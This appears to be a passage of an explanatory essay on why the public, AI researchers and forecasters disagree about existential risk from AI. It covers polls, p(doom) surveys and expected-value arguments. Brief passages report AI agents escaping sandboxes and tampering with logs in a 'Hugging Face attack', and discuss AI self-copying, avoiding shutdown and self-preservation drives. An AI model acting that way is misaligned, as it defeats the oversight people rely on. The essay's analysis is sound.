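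Alarm about AI seems to make the public want to slow its development, but fear of China has the opposite effect. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September poll for Politico in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people in its poll thought America must develop AI faster than China, yet on the whole they wanted development to slow down, and both are possible only if China slows down too.

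### What "concerned" means to a pollster

Polls from this period differ widely on how frightened people are. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while the ABC poll found 33% who saw a high risk of extinction and Jain's survey found 27% who thought it likely. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that asking how concerned people are about extinction is ambiguous. Someone may be concerned because they think it probable, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

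Comparing answers to the same question is therefore safer. An early YouGov survey found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and later YouGov polling found that the share had risen since March 2025. People had been growing more worried well before Coxon resigned.

Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Critics of the extinction story may therefore be closer to public opinion than they think.

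### Dismissal and party politics

People who take the risk seriously accuse those who dismiss it of delaying preparation. Since Trump's posts about a hoax, they have also accused those who dismiss it of making a technical question partisan.

The delay is hard to prove. Trump's refusal of a slowdown may have prevented something stricter than the voluntary agreement he signed with AI companies in September. But Congress passed no frontier AI law under the previous president either, and in September 2026 the House was in recess until November. Trump also did not persuade most of the public. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October poll in which 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI.

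The parties really have changed places. In May 2023 Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to call AI a threat to humanity, according to The Messenger's *Poll*. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) follows a broader question over several years, about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. For mid-September 2026, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the Politico figures down by how people voted in 2024. (Politico's pollster was Public First, a London firm with the same name as the American political network.)

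| Poll | Question | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or the Democratic candidate's voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 70% | 60% | The Messenger |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | 59% | 46% | Pew Research Center |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 49% | 56% | Pew Research Center |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% | The Blaze |
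| October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 24% | 40% | The Pulse of NH |

Trump's posts can't have caused the change, because Pew had already found it in June. The parties had been about level in 2025. Pew found that liberal Democrats had become much more worried since 2023 and conservative Republicans much less, while people nearer the centre had barely changed. Conservatives may have warmed to AI because a president they liked was promoting it, which would have happened even if he had never used the word "hoax". His posts may have widened the gap since June, but the September and October polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether it grew.

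AI isn't yet a purely partisan subject. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and more of Trump's voters wanted a pause (44%) than wanted development to continue (40%). Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined the same Washington forum on the dangers of AI. Voters also haven't decided which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge on handling AI in a September poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, while the poll that Boston 25 News reports found that few Americans saw either party as better.

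Politicians who warn about AI can make the subject partisan too. If Democrats campaign on the danger from AI and Republicans campaign against overreaction, voters can pick a view by party without hearing any argument about the technology.

### Why both sides cite Y2K

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would behave as if it were 1900. Some people predicted that this flaw, known as the Y2K bug, would cause bank failures, power cuts and plane crashes. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and almost nothing went wrong.

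People who warn about AI say that the repairs worked, while sceptics say that the disaster was never coming. The quiet night alone can't show who is right, because it fits both explanations. Suppose you had thought the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that repairs had an 80% chance of preventing a real disaster. After nothing happened, your estimate of the chance that the danger had been real should have fallen only from 50% to 44%.

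A better test of the Y2K warnings is what happened to people who didn't prepare. Pinker, who cites Y2K as a case of techno-apocalyptic delusion, notes that many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no problems either. This counts strongly against the worst predictions but less against the repairs as a whole, because unprepared countries relied less on computers and often used software that American companies had already fixed.

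Some of the faults that programmers missed did real damage. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The stories about falling aeroplanes were wrong, but most of the spending probably went on ordinary faults like this one.

Y2K was also an easier problem than AI. Everyone knew the date and the cause, and each company had its own reasons to fix its computers. With AI, nobody knows the date, and a company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

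AI has already presented the same difficulty in judging afterwards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will know what the model would have done on customers' computers, and people can call the decision either a narrow escape or a publicity stunt. Some of the best evidence about Y2K was the faults that programmers found before 2000. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a public record of what outside evaluators found in a model and what its developer changed as a result.

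## How each side weighs present evidence against a future loss

Prakash Narayanan, the podcaster who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero, also told Shapira there was a 5% chance that silicon would have replaced every human body by then. Many people would call that the end of humanity, but Narayanan evidently doesn't, so his zero and Hubinger's 10% are partly estimates of different things.

Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some insiders' figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone could agree with Williams and still have a p(doom) of 35% if they thought a slowdown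 had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger.

Clarifying the wording doesn't remove the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists p(doom) estimates of 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Yudkowsky would still disagree whatever deadline was chosen.

Two people can respond sensibly to the same event and end up further apart. Suppose both think the Hugging Face attack was three times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in a world where it won't. If one of them put the chance of catastrophe at 25% before the attack and the other put it at 0.1%, they should now be at 50% and 0.3%, and the gap between them has doubled. To bring the second person up to 10%, an event would have to be over a hundred times likelier in the dangerous world. Few news stories are that informative, so people's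 conclusions depend a great deal on where they start.

### What AI researchers say

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal during the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Most participants answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

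| What is the probability of this outcome from... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median answer is twice as high. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the 2022 survey had the same pattern, which suggests that mentioning a cause makes the outcome seem more likely.

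The gap between median and mean comes from a minority with very high estimates. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, with the two highest answers making up almost three-quarters of the total. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the estimate you'd get, on average, by picking a researcher at random and believing them. People on either side can therefore support their case with a true figure from the same survey.

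Worried people may also have been more likely to reply. About 15% of those invited responded, and if everyone else would have answered zero, the mean for the first question would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4%. That extreme assumption surely gives too low a figure, but it shows how much non-response could have skewed the result.

Sceptics can also find support in the survey, where 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI's future risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and a researcher can reasonably hold both opinions.

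AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and between 41% and 51% had already answered 10% or more in 2023, depending on the wording. In the new survey 51% did, so a fairly small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

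The new survey also predates the Hugging Face attack and the other events of 2026. It probably underrepresents staff at frontier developers, because their employers publish less than they used to.

Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked almost the same question as Grace's researchers, gave a median answer of around 50% beforehand. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample, and neither are the insiders who speak to journalists and film-makers. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

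*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models. Their median estimate of the risk was 10%, with far less spread than among human experts. This adds no independent support to the human figure, since the models were probably trained on the human surveys.

The meaning of a 10% risk also depends on how catastrophe is defined. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, without further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded that amount. The study behind the figure, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also asked the experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025–2030. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks,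 the most common choice.

### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents regarded AI as a controllable tool, much like other software, while others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species.

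Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced general AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
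| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last row is surprising because much of the argument between Pinker and his critics is about whether an AI would want to stay switched on, and the three groups nearly agree on that question. They disagree much more about whether people could switch it off anyway. These results are only suggestive, because the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

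Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the fewest terms from AI safety, and concluded that the field should explain its basic ideas better. It might help. But ignorance can also be a result of disbelief, since people who think astrology is nonsense can rarely tell you what a rising sign is. (The paper's summary says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Its detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it, so the smaller figure looks like a mistake.)

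### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed about AI risk mainly out of ignorance, a long and well-informed discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

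For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The discussion contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

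The definition of catastrophe was strict. It required either extinction or at least a million years with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Machines ruling permanently over a prosperous world of eight billion people wouldn't count, though this would probably count as "severe disempowerment" in Grace's survey. The difference in definitions may explain a little of the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the AI researchers' 5%.

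Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those due to be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average over the possible answers.

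Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one group. Sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power, or new lethal technologies, while concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Economic growth and most measures of AI's abilities would have moved neither group much. The institute's later work fits this finding, since a person can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

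The two groups of 2023 agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace people as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

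They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would stay difficult. People still argue about that last point in much the same way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. Noahpinion advises readers not to listen to biologists who say such things, because experts assume that what is hard for people is hard in general, and AI mastered language even though linguists could not explain it. But AI learned language from an enormous amount of text, and the biologists say comparable data about viruses doesn't exist.

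The two groups' disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Neither comparison is very close. Mammoths didn't create humans or supply their energy, as people do with AI, and slow change in the past is a poor guide if AI speeds up research.

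The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030. In the Hugging Face attack, agents got out of their sandboxes and tampered with logs, which is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for. But the published findings don't show that the agents could copy themselves and resist a shutdown, so the METR question is still open. Even a clear yes might not change sceptics' estimates much. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a useful crux, bad news raises a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 3.4%.

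### When a precaution pays

Governments can't wait for these groups to agree, and they may not need to. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is what the precaution costs. Set L at 100. If a precaution removes a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1) and costs 0.5, it pays when p is above 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 5%.

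Scott Alexander's lowest estimate is 20%, which makes the precaution worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, or four times its cost. For a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1%, it is worth 0.01, a fiftieth of its cost. Alexander should therefore take the precaution and the sceptic should refuse it, even if they agree on r and C.

But a cost of 0.5 is extremely high. If L is the deaths of all eight billion people now alive, 0.5 equals 40 million deaths. Hardly any proposal has a cost that high. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million deaths, a cost of 0.075. The cost of outside inspectors would be far lower. The values of r and C in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on them.

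| Precaution | r | C | Pays if p is above | At 20% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | Yes | No |
| One-year slowdown that everyone observes | 10% | 0.075 | 0.75% | Yes | No |
| One-year slowdown that rivals ignore | 0.1% | 0.075 | 75% | No | No |
| Outside inspectors | 1% | 0.0005 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |

Alexander and the sceptic would both hire the inspectors, even though their estimates differ two-hundredfold. Two people who both put p at 10% could still disagree completely about a slowdown if they disagree about r, for example because one expects China to join and the other expects China to overtake. If the country that overtakes is less careful, r is negative and the slowdown makes things worse. People will also see more harm in delay if they expect AI to cure cancer soon than if they expect more chatbots.

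Some of the institute's sceptics seem to have reasoned this way. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. For that loss, L is 60, and the inspectors would be worthwhile at either probability. But the slowdown that everyone complies with would be worthwhile only if p were above 1.25%, so it would make sense at 25% but not at 1%. The same is true of the precaution that is as harmful as 40 million deaths.

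### Numbers too shaky to use

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of extinction by asteroid from physics and observed orbits. People who forecast extinction by AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think they are turning a feeling into a number. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't help much, because it doesn't show skill at predicting very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable citizens can reject.

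Critics of these forecasts can find plenty of support in the surveys. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first been shown the odds of other unlikely events. And in the survey AI Impacts ran in December 2024, researchers gave two dates that are hard to reconcile. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

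Even the method of combining estimates matters. Someone who trusts Alexander (20%) and the sceptic (0.1%) equally could take the ordinary average of their figures, which is about 10% and above the 5% threshold. Many forecasters prefer the geometric average of the odds, which gives about 1.6%, well below the threshold. A government that based a hugely expensive policy on such a calculation would be letting the choice of averaging method decide the matter.

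One reply is that a government that turns down the inspectors in the table is acting as if p were below 0.05%, even if it never states a number, and nobody has reliable evidence for such a low figure either. Another is that the rule only requires a view on which side of the threshold p falls, not an exact value. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the inspectors are worth their cost across the whole range.

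Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they favour policies that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be. Their objection is weak against precautions that require little sacrifice but strong against those that require a lot. The policy people are arguing about is a slowdown that everyone complies with, and its threshold of 0.75% is in the middle of the disputed range.

The essayists in Breakthrough Journal also distrust "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They would drop extinction as the standard and plan for disasters that are easier to imagine, most of which involve people misusing AI. The rule still works for these disasters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 80 million people, which makes L equal to 1. If the inspectors remove 1% of that risk, they are worth 0.001, twice what they cost, even without counting extinction.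 But a government that plans only for misuse would have little reason to study what a system does when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

### Stakes that swamp the evidence

L = 100 counts only people alive today. Many philosophers would add everyone who might live later if humanity survives. If those future people matter a million times as much in total, the threshold in the first example falls from 5% to one in twenty million. No sceptic could produce enough evidence to bring the probability below that, so the size of the loss would decide the argument regardless of any evidence about AI.

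Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. He's almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is big enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability that he's honest still gives more than the wallet is worth. Most people conclude that something is wrong with this reasoning.

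The same reasoning can also justify the opposite policy. If a one-in-twenty-million chance of disaster is enough to justify slowing AI down, then a small chance that AI might save humanity from an asteroid or a plague is a reason not to, since the delay might be fatal. The whole future is at stake in both cases, so the size of the loss doesn't favor either policy, and people still have to ask which danger is more likely.

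The main warnings about AI don't depend on this trick, though. Hubinger's estimate is 10%, about the chance of tossing three heads in a row. Even if the risk were only 0.1%, a precaution that cut it by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive. A sceptic might still reject the precaution as too expensive.

### Why not short the market?

If stated probabilities are so unreliable, perhaps we should look at what people do with their money. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks people who expect doom why they don't short the market (bet that share prices will fall). In a post listed by Shapira, he says they should be buying puts, which are contracts that let the owner sell shares at a fixed price and so make money when the market falls below it.

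The obvious weakness of the test is that nobody can collect after extinction. A put helps only if prices fall while there is still someone to pay you and something to buy. Suppose you give extinction a 10% chance within a decade, and think investors would see it coming in one case out of five. That leaves a 2% chance that the bet pays for the reason you bought it. If the puts cost 2% of your savings every year, you will probably have spent about a fifth of your savings by the end of the decade. The odds of a payout would be worse in the scenario "AI 2027" describes, because people trust the AI until it kills them and so have little reason to sell.

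Shapira has another answer. He values shares on a doomer's assumptions and gets about 20 times next year's expected profits, roughly the level at which the American market already trades. A simple formula shows how this could happen. If investors want a return of 8% a year and profits grow by 3%, a share is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times its profits. A 10% risk of extinction per decade is about 1% a year. Adding that risk has nearly the same effect as raising the required return to 9%, which cuts the value to about 17 times profits. But if AI also raises profit growth to 4% a year, the value goes back to 20. The same share price can therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual from AI, or that they expect both faster profit growth and some risk of extinction.

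Cowen's argument from interest rates is stronger, as Shapira concedes. People who expect the world to end soon have a reason to borrow and spend rather than save, and so do people who expect AI to make them rich. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected either outcome soon, long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, should be high, and at the time they weren't. Borrowers, unlike holders of a put, would benefit before the world ended, so the test works even for extinction.

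A moderate risk of extinction may not be visible in interest rates. A 10% chance per decade should add only about one percentage point, and rates often move by more than that because of inflation, government borrowing or a central bank's decision. Calm markets are decent evidence that investors don't expect the world to end in the next few years, but they don't show whether the risk is closer to Hubinger's 10% or the sceptics' 0.1%. Investors may also know no more about alignment than anyone else. Similarly, paying into a pension doesn't show that an engineer at Anthropic secretly disbelieves in the danger, because a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade still leaves a 90% chance of needing the money.
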